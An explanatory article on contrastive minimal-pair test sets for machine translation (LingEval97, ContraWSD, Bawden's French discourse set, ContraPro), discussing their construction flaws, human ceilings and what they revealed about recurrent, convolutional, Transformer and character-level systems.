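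Similar rules can produce different test sets. Vamvas and Sennrich later built new pairs from the news test sets of the same years, deleting *un-* only from adjectives, adverbs and nouns whose polarity this reverses. They got 408 such pairs, compared with 586 in LingEval97. Some German words that begin with these letters are not negative (*ungefähr* means "approximately"), so the words included in the test depend on the exact wording of the rule.

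### Wrong German or wrong translation

Sennrich expected that changing the number of the verb would always introduce an error, but the error isn't always grammatical. The German pronoun *sie* means both "she" and "they", so *sie kommt* ("she is coming") and *sie kommen* ("they are coming") are both grammatical. If the English sentence has "she", the plural version is still a mistranslation. LingEval97 puts the 2,520 pairs of this kind in their own category because they test whether a system carries over the meaning of the source, while most agreement pairs can be solved from the German alone.

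Changing the verb to break subject-verb agreement can leave the sentence grammatical but change its meaning. In Sennrich's example about Robert Lewandowski, the plural *hatten* makes "the best chances" the subject, so the altered sentence says that the chances had Lewandowski. A reader rejects it because it is absurd, and a translation system can also give it a lower probability because the English sentence has a different subject.

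Changing the gender of a German article does not always introduce an error. "The 20-year-old" is *der 20-Jährige* for a man and *die 20-Jährige* for a woman, so the edit can turn one correct translation into another. The newspaper story may have made the person's gender clear, but the system receives only one sentence.

Agreement is sometimes optional. Competent German speakers waver between a singular and a plural verb after certain subjects, such as some joined by *und*. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) reanalyses two collections of sentence pairs for which every individual human judgment is public. In one French pair, most of Pierre's friends are organising a party, and the verb after *la majorité des amis* is plural in the supposedly correct sentence and singular in the supposedly wrong one. Of the twelve native speakers of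 Quebec French who judged the pair, six chose each version.

Before editing any sentences for *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a collection of sentence pairs in 101 languages, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) checked whether the edits would produce errors. They counted how often plural subjects take plural verbs in text annotated by linguists. In Dutch, when the subject comes first, they do so 98.9 percent of the time, so a singular verb is almost certainly an error. The figure is only 16.1 percent in Turkish, where marking the plural on the verb is optional. A test that treated the singular as wrong there would penalise a model for preferring the more common of two correct forms. They discarded an edit if the agreement rate was significantly below 90 percent, and dropped all subjects joined by a conjunction.

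The reference can also contain an error, since translators make mistakes. When Vamvas and Sennrich compared human references with the output of commercial translation systems, the systems' output occasionally contained the word that was meant to be the error in the altered version. They examined these rare cases and found that the human reference was usually wrong.

### How far twenty pairs can go

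Sennrich estimated the damage from these faults by hand. For each category, he took 20 pairs that the best system had failed and tried to pick out the correct version. He counted undecidable pairs, such as the one about the 20-year-old, as wrong, although guessing would have got some of them right. From the results he calculated a human ceiling for each category, the accuracy a person could be expected to reach. The ceilings range from 98.5 percent for removed negations to 99.9 percent for added ones.

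The published percentages fit a calculation that multiplies the best system's failure rate by the share of the 20 pairs that the human judge also got wrong. For noun phrases, the system that won the 2016 competition failed 273 of 21,813 pairs, or 1.25 percent. If the judge missed 9 or 10 of the 20, a human would also get about 0.6 percent of all the pairs wrong, which gives the published ceiling of 99.4 percent. The numbers of missed pairs in the last column below are reconstructed from the published ceilings using this calculation.

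| Error type | Pairs | Failed by the 2016 winner | Human ceiling (%) | Implied misses out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase agreement | 21,813 | 273 | 99.4 | 9 or 10 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 35,105 | 1,198 | 99.8 | 1 |
| Separable verb particle | 2,450 | 95 | 99.8 | 1 |
| Negation added | 22,760 | 291 | 99.9 | 1 or 2 |
| Negation removed | 4,043 | 297 | 98.5 | 4 |

The ceiling for names is 99.0 percent. Another system did better than the competition winner on names, so it is unclear which system's failures the 20 pairs came from.

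Even with a ceiling of 99.4, if the reconstruction is right, a person would have been stuck or misled on nearly half of the noun phrase pairs that the best system failed. Failures on those pairs reveal little about the system. But in subject-verb agreement, a person would have avoided 19 of the 20 failures.

With only 20 pairs, these estimates are imprecise. If a judge misses 4 out of 20, the true share of misses could plausibly lie between 6 and 44 percent (95 percent interval), and the ceiling for removed negations between 96.8 and 99.6 percent. For subject-verb agreement, a single miss is compatible with a ceiling as low as 99.2 percent. These ranges are narrow enough to show that the systems of 2017 had real weaknesses, since most of their scores were several points below the ceiling, but too wide to interpret the last point or two of a very good system's score.

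Sennrich checked only pairs that the system failed, which also limits what the check can find. Where both versions are acceptable, a system will pass some of the pairs by luck, and the judge never sees those. Counting every undecidable pair as wrong partly compensates for this. If the system passes half of the undecidable pairs, the two effects cancel, and the ceiling equals the score of a person who guesses when in doubt. The check also misses pairs that are too easy, and nothing compensates for that. If the program accidentally introduced a second, glaring error, any decent system would pass the pair, so it would not appear in a sample of failures.

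A single judge is also unreliable. Tang and Qu had about 20 judgments for each of 348 English pairs and 12 for each of 1,693 French pairs. They called a pair's label unsupported if no more than half of the judges chose the sentence that was meant to be correct, which happened in 5.5 percent of the English pairs and 6.6 percent of the French ones. By resampling the judgments, they calculated that a single judge would have caught 47 percent of these unsupported labels in English and 50 percent in French. Most of a single judge's objections were also misplaced, since the other judges supported the label in 84 percent of the English pairs that the judge rejected and 78 percent of the French ones.

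Their pairs test grammar in one language, while someone judging a translation can also use the source sentence, so the percentages don't apply directly to LingEval97. But they suggest that a second and third reader would have been useful.

*RuBLiMP* (Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger check of automatically edited sentences, in Russian. The method was much the same as Sennrich's, with real sentences, a parser and editing rules written by linguists. It produced 45 types of pair, with 1,000 pairs of each. After training, 20 linguistics students judged 50 pairs of every type, with control items hidden among them. They judged 94.35 percent of the pairs sound, with results for individual phenomena ranging from 91.8 percent for the cases that verbs and prepositions require to 100 percent for reflexive pronouns.

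Taktasheva and colleagues sampled from all their pairs, not just from one system's failures, so their figure includes faults that Sennrich's method could not detect. Their rules also generate errors that are harder to produce correctly, such as errors of tense and verbal aspect, so a fault rate of 5 or 6 percent is not an estimate for LingEval97. It is still a reasonable warning for anyone who builds a new set with rules and does not check a random sample.

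### What a good pair needs

Hu and colleagues formally define minimal pairs within a single language. An incorrect sentence matches a correct one in meaning if, given that the speaker made an error, the speaker was almost certainly trying to express the correct sentence's message. The pair is minimal if a single error separates the two sentences. "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge" form a minimal pair, but "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerge" do not, because several errors separate them.

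The condition on meaning limits the effect of how common each message is. For example, it excludes pairing "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". The second sentence could get the higher probability merely because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia".

This definition has to be looser for translation. The altered sentence may be grammatical, as with *sie* or with *sicher* for *unsicher*, as long as it no longer translates the source correctly. It therefore contains exactly one error if it departs from the source in one respect, whether in grammar or in meaning.

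To test their annotators, Taktasheva and colleagues included faulty pairs among the control items. Some of these broke two rules at once, some changed several parts of the sentence, and some used a word form with more than one reading. A program can easily produce all three faults. Changing one word can break two rules, as in the accidental case error, and a German form like *der* has several readings.

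A good pair should also contain no other clues to the correct answer, and some automatic edits fall short of this. One example from Vamvas and Sennrich uses the German for "The probes unexpectedly become faster or slower." Removing *un-* from the word for "unexpectedly" leaves *erwartet*, the German for "expected", which is clumsy as an adverb. A system may prefer the reference because the other version reads badly, whether or not it has registered the negation in the English. The swapped letters in *Enisgns* produce an unusual string of consonants, so a system that has learned common spelling patterns could reject it without comparing it with the source. A difference in the number of tokens is a similar problem, because it shifts scores for reasons unrelated to grammar.

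One remedy is to edit by hand. In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) built a set of English to Chinese negation pairs modelled on LingEval97. They manually deleted or inserted the five most common Chinese negation words in WMT references. They kept the altered sentences grammatical, so a system can't score them lower for being ungrammatical. This produced 5,067 pairs, compared with the 26,803 negation pairs that Sennrich's rules produced for German.

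Editing by hand does not help if the system was trained on the reference. A model that has memorised a sentence will give it a high probability, so it will pass the pair even if it has not learned the phenomenon. Taktasheva and colleagues screened for this by looking at the least probable tokens in each original sentence, since text from a model's training data tends to contain fewer tokens to which the model gives a very low probability. They kept only pairs whose original sentence showed no sign of having been in the training data of any of the 25 models they tested. The references in LingEval97 come from public test sets, the oldest from 2009, so the web text used to train a large language model may well include them.

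## What did the tests reveal about systems with similar overall scores?

Sennrich ran LingEval97 on the three English–German systems he had trained to compare word pieces with characters. Their BLEU scores were within 0.7 points of each other on both the 2014 and 2016 test sets. For comparison, he also scored the winner of the 2016 competition. It too used word pieces for both input and output, but it was trained on additional German text and combined the predictions of several networks. The table gives BLEU in the first row and contrastive accuracy, in percent, in the others.

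| | Word pieces to word pieces | Word pieces to characters | Characters to characters | 2016 winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, 2016 test set | 26.7 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 34.2 |
| Unseen names | 96.1 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.4 |
| Noun phrase agreement | 95.6 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 98.7 |
| Separable verb particle | 91.1 | 88.0 | 86.7 | 96.1 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 93.4 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 96.6 |
| Negation added | 97.9 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
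| Negation removed | 91.5 | 88.4 | 89.3 | 92.7 |

The systems that generated text character by character failed 1.4 and 1.7 percent of the pairs with unfamiliar names, against 3.9 percent for the system that generated word pieces. But the word-piece system did better at both kinds of grammatical agreement and at verb particles.

The gap between the systems grew with the distance between subject and verb. The word-piece system got 95.2 percent of the agreement pairs right when subject and verb were adjacent and 90.7 percent when they were more than 15 words apart. The system that read word pieces and wrote characters fell from 94.0 to 85.2 percent, and the all-character system fell from 94.5 to 82.3 percent. The failure rate roughly doubled for the word-piece system and more than tripled for the all-character system.

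LingEval97 has at most 844 subject-verb pairs at such distances, so each long-distance figure has a standard error of about one point or more. The word-piece system's lead is too large to be chance, but the 2.9-point gap between the two systems with character-level decoders could be. Chung and colleagues had inferred from BLEU on long sentences that a character-level decoder could keep a sentence coherent, but results on the pairs that tested this directly were less favourable.

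### Missing negations

Sennrich called the deletion of a negation the hardest type of error for the systems he tested. By category average, this is true only of the competition winner, since the three systems he trained did slightly worse on verb particles. But deleting the prefix *un-* was the hardest single edit for all four. The word-piece system passed 86.5 percent of these pairs, the system that read word pieces and wrote characters 78.8, the all-character system 80.5 and the winner 88.4. In about 124 of the 586 pairs, then, the system that passed 78.8 percent gave the higher score to a word like "certain" where the English has "uncertain".

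The articles *ein* ("a") and *kein* ("no") give the cleanest comparison between adding and removing a negation, because swapping them normally leaves a grammatical sentence in either direction. The word-piece system scored the correct translation above one with a wrong *kein* 99.1 percent of the time, but above one with a wrong *ein* only 88.7 percent of the time. This bias towards the affirmative is probably due in part to *ein* being much more common in German text. The scoring formula can't explain it, because Sennrich averaged over tokens, which tends to help the longer version, and the affirmative version is never longer.

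According to Popescu-Belis, the study in which professional translators corrected English–German output also found that the neural system sometimes left out source words, including negations. Such omissions are hard for users to notice because the output still reads well.

The choice between word pieces and characters made almost no difference on the pairs with *sie*, where the verb form shows whether the pronoun means "she" or "they". All three systems scored between 87 and 87.2 percent, and the competition winner scored 90.

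### Were the characters responsible?

Sennrich concluded that there was a trade-off at the time between handling unseen words and producing grammatical sentences. He hoped others would use LingEval97 to find designs that avoided this trade-off, and suggested hybrids of words and characters as candidates.

His experiment is good evidence that these particular systems differed, but weaker evidence about the cause, because the systems differed in more than their text units. The word-piece system had a larger encoder than the others (1,024 units against 512), used different software and a different decoder network, and trained for one week instead of two. He trained each system only once, so part of any gap could come from the random starting values.

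The two systems that output characters shared a decoder design and an encoder size, but one took word pieces as input and the other took characters. They scored within 1.3 points of each other in every category of the table, so the input units seem to have mattered little, except perhaps at long distances.

The competition winner helps separate the effect of the output units from that of general quality. It scored 7.5 BLEU points more than Sennrich's word-piece system and cut the failures on noun phrases from 4.4 to 1.3 percent. But its extra data and networks did almost nothing for names, where failures fell only from 3.9 to 3.6 percent. Outputting characters more than halved the failures on names, and a smaller encoder is unlikely to explain that improvement. This is fairly strong evidence that the output units caused the difference on names. The evidence is weaker for agreement, which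 improved a great deal with extra resources, so the larger encoder may explain some of the word-piece system's lead there.

### Ambiguous nouns

Most of LingEval97 tests grammar. In 2017 Annette Rios, Laura Mascarell and Sennrich used the same procedure to test word meaning in ContraWSD, the set in which *Schlange* can mean a snake or a line of people. For *Absatz*, which can mean a heel, a paragraph or sales, a reference translation that uses "paragraph" would have contrastive versions that use "heel" and "sales".

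All the ambiguous words are nouns, so sentence structure alone doesn't reveal the answer. The builders also tried to exclude wrong translations that a system could reject because of grammar or sound, such as an English noun that needs *a* but follows *an*. The 7,200 German–English items cover 84 senses, and the 6,700 German–French items cover 71. Many of these senses are rare, so finding enough examples took a large amount of translated text, including news, books, European Union publications and United Nations documents.

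The first tests found that recurrent neural systems handled frequent senses (those with more than 2,000 training examples) well. To help with less frequent senses, the builders also tried two kinds of extra input, a separate vector for each sense of a word and information about related words elsewhere in the text. The best German–English result from 2017 was 87.9 percent, by a University of Edinburgh system that combined four networks, compared with about 22 percent for random scoring.

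### Three kinds of network

Researchers soon used LingEval97 and ContraWSD to test a claim about the design of neural networks. The three main designs for translation in 2017 differed in how they passed information from one word to another.

A recurrent network reads a sentence one token at a time and passes a memory from each token to the next, so information about a subject n tokens before the verb goes through n steps. A convolutional network combines each token with its neighbours in a window of k tokens and repeats this in several layers. The information then goes through about n/(k − 1) steps, rounded up, but L layers can reach back only L(k − 1) tokens. In a Transformer, self-attention connects every token directly to every other, so there is always one step. For a subject 16 tokens back and a window of three, the recurrent network takes 16 steps, the convolutional network 8 and the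 Transformer 1.

Jonas Gehring and colleagues, who introduced a convolutional translation system in 2017, and Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the Transformer a month later, both argued that shorter paths through the network make long-distance relations easier to learn. Their systems had better BLEU scores than recurrent ones, which seemed consistent with this argument, but nobody had tested whether better handling of long-distance relations was the reason.

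Tang and colleagues tested it in *Why Self-Attention?*, using the subject-verb pairs of LingEval97 to measure how well systems handle distance and ContraWSD to measure how well they handle meaning. They trained an eight-layer system of each type with the same software and, for English and German, on the same 5.9 million sentence pairs. They later repeated the experiment with six-layer systems, adding other Transformer components, such as several layers of attention, to the recurrent and convolutional networks. The table shows both rounds, with BLEU scores on the 2017 test set and accuracies in percent. Agreement accuracy covers only pairs with more than ten words between subject and verb.

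| System | BLEU, English–German | Distant agreement | BLEU, German–English | Senses, German–English | Senses, German–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 25.1 | 95.1 | 30.1 | 84.0 | 72.2 |
| Convolutional | 25.2 | 84.9 | 30.4 | 82.3 | 72.7 |
| Transformer | 27.5 | 97.1 | 33.7 | 90.3 | 76.7 |
| Recurrent, second round | 26.5 | 96.9 | 32.2 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| Convolutional, second round | 26.6 | 85.0 | 32.2 | 87.2 | 74.7 |
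| Transformer, second round | 27.4 | 96.6 | 33.3 | 89.1 | 76.8 |

In the first round, the recurrent and convolutional systems differed by only 0.1 BLEU points, but the recurrent system was 10.2 points better at agreement between distant words. The convolutional system should have been better at this according to the path-length argument.

Tang and colleagues found no evidence that the Transformer or the convolutional network was better than a recurrent one at agreement over long distances. The Transformer led the recurrent system by 2 points at distant agreement, but a more elaborate recurrent system that they also trained reached 96.3 percent and did as well as the Transformer or better once the distance was 13 words or more. If short paths were the reason for the Transformer's lead, the lead should have grown with distance. In the second round, the recurrent system was ahead by 0.3 points,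 which is practically a tie. Path length may still matter, but it did not explain the difference in BLEU.

### Choosing a system by BLEU

The convolutional network had a more specific problem, since its eight layers and window of three let it reach back only 16 tokens. Tang and colleagues varied this distance and measured both scores.

| Layers | Window | Reach in tokens | BLEU, 2014 test set | Distant agreement (%) |
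|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 22.9 | 81.1 |
| 6 | 3 | 12 | 23.6 | 82.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 16 | 23.9 | 84.9 |
| 8 | 5 | 32 | 23.5 | 89.7 |
| 8 | 7 | 48 | 23.3 | 91.3 |

Agreement improved with every increase in the convolutional network's reach, but BLEU peaked at 16 tokens and then fell. A developer who chose by BLEU would have picked a network that failed 15 percent of the distant agreement pairs over one that failed 9 percent. Limited reach explained only part of the problem, since the convolutional system also did worse than the recurrent one when the subject was well within its window. A deeper convolutional system that Gehring and colleagues had released scored 92.7 percent, still below the recurrent system.

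Tang and colleagues found something similar when they tested a 2018 claim by Tran, Bisazza and Monz that a Transformer was worse than a recurrent network at subject-verb agreement. They got the same outcome when they copied that study's small network and trained on only about 135,000 sentence pairs. A Transformer's attention has several "heads", parallel calculations that can each concentrate on different words. The Transformer scored 71.9 percent at distant agreement with two heads, 73.8 with four and 75.3 with eight, while the recurrent network scored 77.7. BLEU on the 2014 set barely moved, at 9.6, 9.5 and 9.4. Adding heads therefore improved agreement without improving the overall score, and the number of heads explained part of the Transformer's poor showing. These systems were very weak translators, though, so the figures may not carry over to strong ones.

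### Why the Transformer was better at meaning

In the first round, the Transformer's strength was word senses. It beat the recurrent system by 6.3 points from German to English and by 4.5 from German to French. It also beat Edinburgh's 2017 system by 2.4 points, although Edinburgh's BLEU score was 1.4 points higher. Tang and colleagues attributed this reversal to the 10 million extra sentence pairs of machine-translated news in Edinburgh's training data. News text raises BLEU on a news test but helps less with ContraWSD, whose sentences come from many kinds of text.

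They concluded that Transformers are especially good at extracting meaning from the source sentence. The second round weakened this conclusion, because the Transformer's lead over the recurrent system shrank to 1.0 and 0.9 points. Much of its original advantage seems to have come from components that can be added to a recurrent network. This is a good reason to distrust a comparison of two designs when only one uses the latest engineering.

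Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, studied how such systems choose a sense for an ambiguous noun. They found that the decoder concentrated its attention on the noun itself, although they had expected it to give extra attention to the surrounding words. In the Transformer, ambiguous nouns received an average attention weight of 0.74, compared with 0.69 for nouns in general and 0.57 for all words. They inferred that the encoder had already worked the context into its representation of the noun. The decoder contributes too, since in the first round a Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 86.1 percent, between the purely recurrent system and the pure Transformer.

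These results were soon out of date. Nearly every entry in the 2018 news competition used the Transformer, according to Popescu-Belis. In *The Word Sense Disambiguation Test Suite at WMT18*, Rios, Müller and Sennrich (2018) checked the competitors' own translations and found that accuracy on ambiguous nouns had risen from 81 percent for the leading systems of 2016 to 93 percent for the best of 2018.

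### Characters and bytes since 2017

Word pieces prevailed over characters in the dispute that LingEval97 was meant to settle. *Improving Language and Modality Transfer in Translation by Character-level Modeling* (Tsiamas, Dale and Costa-jussà, 2025) summarises a 2022 study by Libovický and colleagues of why fully character-level translation had not caught on. Libovický and colleagues blamed its lower efficiency, and they could not confirm earlier findings that such systems adapt better to new subject areas and word forms.

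In 2024, Edman and colleagues compared two language models as translation systems: ByT5, which reads and writes bytes (the units in which computers store characters), and mT5, its word-piece counterpart. They found that small units still helped, most of all when there were few translated sentences to learn from. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026) cites the same comparison as evidence that small units also help with rare words and with languages that have complicated word forms.

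Sennrich's finding about copied names also has a recent parallel in transliteration between Tajik, which uses Cyrillic letters, and Farsi, which uses Arabic ones. *A Systematic Benchmark of Machine Transliteration Models for the Tajik-Farsi Language Pair* (2026) found that working in bytes was critical for accurate conversion between the two scripts, and that a small version of mT5 did worst of the neural models. A Transformer trained from scratch on 40,000 pairs also beat mBART-large, a large pretrained word-piece model, in one direction.

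Recent translation research often uses small units, such as characters or bytes, only for the input. Tsiamas and colleagues trained a character-level encoder for 75 languages and paired it with an existing decoder. Their system outperformed word-piece models when translating from languages with little data and from languages it had not seen in training. *A Pilot Study of Autocompleting Tokenizers* (Wexler and Hopkins, 2026) used bytes for the source sentence and word pieces for the translation. Word-piece output avoids the long sequences that had worried critics of character-level decoders. Sennrich did not test this combination.

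Byte-level systems process long sequences, so they need more time and memory than word-piece systems, and they usually translate worse. Wexler and Hopkins tried to reduce the time and memory by shortening the source text. A small language model predicted each source byte from the bytes before it, and the program removed the bytes it predicted confidently. Removing almost a third of the English bytes left the English–French BLEU score almost unchanged, at 33.3 compared with 33.2. With even more bytes removed, scores for translation into English stayed about the same for Finnish and improved for Russian and Chinese. They measured quality only with BLEU and a similar score for character sequences, so the results don't show whether grammatical agreement suffered.

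In language modelling generally, the penalty for small units may be disappearing. The Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes into patches of varying length, using shorter patches where the text is hard to predict. According to *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025), it performs about as well as word-piece models at 8 billion parameters. The 2017 trade-off therefore looks like a limitation of the networks of the time.

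### Negation and word senses today

Dropped negations have become rare in simple sentences. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) tested how six openly available language models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, translate short negated sentences from four languages. In the final test, each model kept the negation in at least 96 of 100 sentences from English, Vietnamese and French. The counts for Chinese ran from 89 to 97, mostly because the checking program looked only for words like *not*. On a companion set of Chinese sentences, the program counted 49 failures across the six models, 44 of which were translations such as "unclear" for "not clear".

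The models also did well on longer sentences adapted from a standard translation test, although they kept the meaning slightly less often for negated sentences than for affirmative ones. LingEval97 had found a much larger gap in the same direction. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Nguyen and colleagues judged the translations the models produced and used other language pairs.

Translating a negation is easier than answering a question that contains one. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that adding *not* to a question left recent models' answers unchanged in 37 to 71 percent of cases. For example, they named Madrid when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain.

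Ambiguous words have remained a problem for longer. *DMDTEval* (2025) describes them as a key challenge for large language models that translate texts from different subject areas, where the same word can need different translations. *Inspicio* (2026), a paper on word senses in historical languages, reviews tests of how well language models identify the sense of a word in context. Larger models do better, and in a 2025 comparison the best came close to specialised systems but did worse than expert human annotators. Even the strongest models make mistakes on rare senses, which were also difficult for recurrent systems in the first tests with ContraWSD.

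## How are errors tested that depend on earlier sentences?

LingEval97 gives a system one sentence at a time, but some errors depend on earlier sentences. For example, in the film subtitle "It could get tangled in your hair," "it" can become *er*, *sie* or *es* in German, depending on whether the noun it stands for is masculine, feminine or neuter. All three translations are grammatical. The previous line in the film mentions a bat, and the German word for bat, *Fledermaus*, is feminine, so only "Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen" is right.

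A translated pronoun has to match the gender of the word the translator chose for its antecedent, the noun it refers to. The English does not always determine that gender. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* gives an example in which someone hasn't been to the river for a while and is glad to see it again. French has two words for "river", the feminine *rivière* and the masculine *fleuve*, so "it" has to be *la* after *rivière* and *le* after *fleuve*. To choose the right pronoun, a system therefore needs its own earlier translation as well as the earlier English.

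A system that translates each sentence separately, as most did in 2018, can only guess how to translate "it" into German when the noun it refers to is in an earlier sentence. It will usually guess *es*, the most common translation. Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018) found in *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* that "it" corresponded to *es* about four times as often as to *sie* in their training data, and nearly six times as often as to *er*.

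Several groups were already building context-aware systems, which also read earlier sentences, but it was hard to tell whether the systems used them. BLEU scores barely change when a few pronouns are wrong. In 2017, the two best entries in the yearly pronoun prediction competition looked only at the sentence containing the pronoun, because many of the antecedents were in that same sentence. A test of context therefore needs examples where the sentence alone doesn't show which translation is correct.

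### Four pairs with the same English

In *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues (2017) wrote English–French pairs by hand in blocks of four. In one block, a speaker says how much they hate flies and points out another one. The test sentence is the reply, "Don't worry, I'll kill it for you." The English is the same in all four pairs, and only the French translation of the earlier line changes.

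| Noun in the earlier French line | Gender | Correct pronoun | Wrong pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mouches* (flies) | feminine | *la* | *le* |
| *moucherons* (gnats) | masculine | *le* | *la* |
| *araignées* (spiders) | feminine | *la* | *le* |
| *papillons* (butterflies) | masculine | *le* | *la* |

A system without context computes the same two scores in every row, one for the reply with *la* and one for the reply with *le*. If it scores *la* higher, it passes the two feminine rows and fails the two masculine ones, and if it scores *le* higher, it does the reverse. Either way it passes two of the four pairs, so it gets exactly 50 percent on the whole set, however good or biased it is. Reading the earlier English doesn't help, since that is also the same in all four rows.

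The spiders and butterflies are deliberate mistranslations. Bawden and colleagues called these items "semi-correct" because the noun is wrong but the pronoun agrees with it. They test whether a system matches the pronoun to the French noun before it, even when that noun is wrong.

The pronoun set has 50 such blocks, or 200 pairs. A companion set of 200 pairs tests word choice in the same way, with two pairs to a block. For example, "steeper" in "It's a little steeper than I was expecting" should be translated with *cher* ("expensive") after a line about a price of £50, but with *raide* ("steep") after a question about someone's feet. Other blocks test repetition. If the earlier line translates "crazy" as *dingue*, the next line should use *dingue* again and not its synonym *fou*.

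Bawden and colleagues trained their systems on 29 million pairs of subtitles. The table gives contrastive accuracy in percent for four of them.

| System | All pronouns | Masc. singular | Fem. singular | Masc. plural | Fem. plural | Word choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 50.0 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 50.0 |
| Separate encoder for the previous English sentence | 50.0 | 64 | 36 | 80 | 20 | 53.0 |
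| Previous and current sentence translated together | 63.5 | 92 | 50 | 84 | 28 | 52.0 |
| Separate encoder, and both sentences translated together | 72.5 | 100 | 40 | 90 | 36 | 57.0 |

The system without context gave the masculine pronoun a higher probability in four blocks out of five, so on this balanced set it scored 80 percent on masculine items and 20 percent on feminine ones. The same bias would have produced a respectable score on an unbalanced set with mostly masculine antecedents.

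The two systems that also translate the previous sentence did much better than the others. They generate the French for both sentences together, so the decoder still has the earlier French noun in memory when it reaches the pronoun. They still strongly favoured masculine pronouns. Even the best system passed only 36 percent of the feminine plural items, so it usually gave *ils* a higher score where the French needed *elles*.

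The system whose only context was the previous English sentence beat the system without context by 0.5 to 1 BLEU point on three of four film genres, but it scored no better on pronouns. A BLEU gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean better pronoun translation.

With 200 pairs, the standard error of a score near 50 percent is about 3.5 points, so the best system's 57 percent on word choice is only two standard errors above guessing. Müller and colleagues also criticized the small size of hand-made sets in general, and added that picking examples by hand introduces biases. They also noted that Bawden's antecedents are always in the sentence immediately before, so a system that can use earlier sentences gains no advantage on this set.

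More recent models can get nearly all the items right. In an experiment on half of each set, GPT-4o was told to reason step by step before picking the better of two translations, and it chose correctly for 97 percent of the pronoun items and 96 percent of the word-choice items. The same instruction lowered the older GPT-4's accuracy on pronouns from 94 to 88 percent. The items had been public for years by then, so the models' training data may have included some of them.

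### Extracting 12,000 pronouns from film subtitles

Müller and colleagues wanted a test set large enough for confident comparisons, so they extracted one automatically from OpenSubtitles, a public collection of film subtitles. Their set, ContraPro, tests the translation of English "it" into German *er*, *sie* and *es*.

They used coreference tools, programs that find the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing, and a word-alignment program, which matches each English word to its German counterpart. A pair of subtitles qualified if it met four conditions:

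- The English contains "it", and the German contains *er*, *sie* or *es* as a singular pronoun.
- The alignment program matches these two pronouns to each other.
- The coreference tools link each pronoun to other mentions of the same thing.
- The alignment program also matches the English antecedent to the German one.

These conditions discard most of the candidates. Müller and colleagues accepted the loss because coreference tools make many mistakes, and a pair is unlikely to meet all four conditions by accident. For *es*, they relied on the English links alone, because their German tool does not trace what *es* refers to. *Es* often refers to nothing, as in "it is raining", or to a whole statement.

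The test set has 12,000 items, 4,000 for each pronoun, drawn at random from the pairs that qualified. Each item has two contrastive translations that use the other two pronouns, so random scoring would pass a third of the items. In the bat item, for example, the correct pronoun is *sie*, and the contrastive translations use *er* and *es*.

If only the pronoun were changed, a system could sometimes reject the wrong version without knowing what the pronoun refers to. Suppose a reference says of a lamp, *Sie hat ihren Glanz verloren* ("It has lost its shine"). Changing only the pronoun gives *Er hat ihren Glanz verloren* ("He has lost her shine"), which a system could reject just because it sounds odd. Müller and colleagues therefore changed the possessive as well, to *Er hat seinen Glanz verloren*. Their wrong versions are grammatical as long as the antecedent is outside the sentence.

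In four out of five items, the antecedent is in an earlier sentence. In the remaining 2,400, it is in the same sentence as the pronoun, so a system that sees only that sentence has the information it needs to translate the pronoun.

### What the 2018 systems scored

Müller and colleagues trained their systems on 5.8 million sentence pairs, mostly without document boundaries. The context-aware systems could read one previous sentence. The table shows BLEU on two news test sets and accuracy in percent for four recurrent systems.

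| System | BLEU, 2017 | BLEU, 2018 | All pronouns | *es* | *er* | *sie* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 23.0 | 33.7 | 44 | 85 | 17 | 31 |
| Separate encoder for the previous English sentence | 23.5 | 33.5 | 43 | 80 | 20 | 29 |
| Previous and current sentence translated together | 23.8 | 34.5 | 53 | 84 | 32 | 42 |
| Separate encoder, both sentences translated together, shared word vectors | 24.2 | 34.1 | 60 | 87 | 45 | 48 |

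The best system uses the design that scored highest on the French set, but its two encoders also share the vectors that represent words, which raised its accuracy from 55 to 60 percent. Müller and colleagues suspected that a separate encoder has too little to learn from, because only a few words in a text depend on the previous sentence.

The best system gained 16 points in pronoun accuracy over the one without context, but only 1.2 BLEU points on the 2017 news and 0.4 on the 2018 news. News contains few pronouns of this kind, which may explain the small gains. But the researchers also had the systems translate the 12,000 ContraPro sentences, every one of which contains a pronoun under test. BLEU rose only from 19.4 to 20.1 there, and the system with 53 percent pronoun accuracy scored slightly higher than the one with 60 percent.

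The mismatch between BLEU and pronoun accuracy is clearer for a Transformer with an encoder for the previous English sentence. It had a case-insensitive BLEU score of 25.3 on the 2017 news, compared with 24.8 for the best recurrent system, but it scored 49 percent on the pronouns, while the recurrent system scored 60 percent.

The breakdown by pronoun can also show that a higher overall score isn't a real improvement. Another Transformer, which translated two sentences together, scored 49 percent overall against 47 for the Transformer without context, but only because it favored *es*, the most common pronoun, more strongly. Its accuracy on *es* was 91 percent, up from 81, while accuracy fell from 22 to 20 percent on *er* and from 38 to 36 on *sie*.

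Larger systems show the same tendency. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023), in *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*, trained one on whole documents and had it generate its own translations of the ContraPro items. When the antecedent was in an earlier sentence, it produced the correct pronoun for 94 percent of the *es* items, 30 percent of the *sie* items and 21 percent of the *er* items. Scores on the original test have risen considerably since 2018, and a language model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 83 percent in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*.

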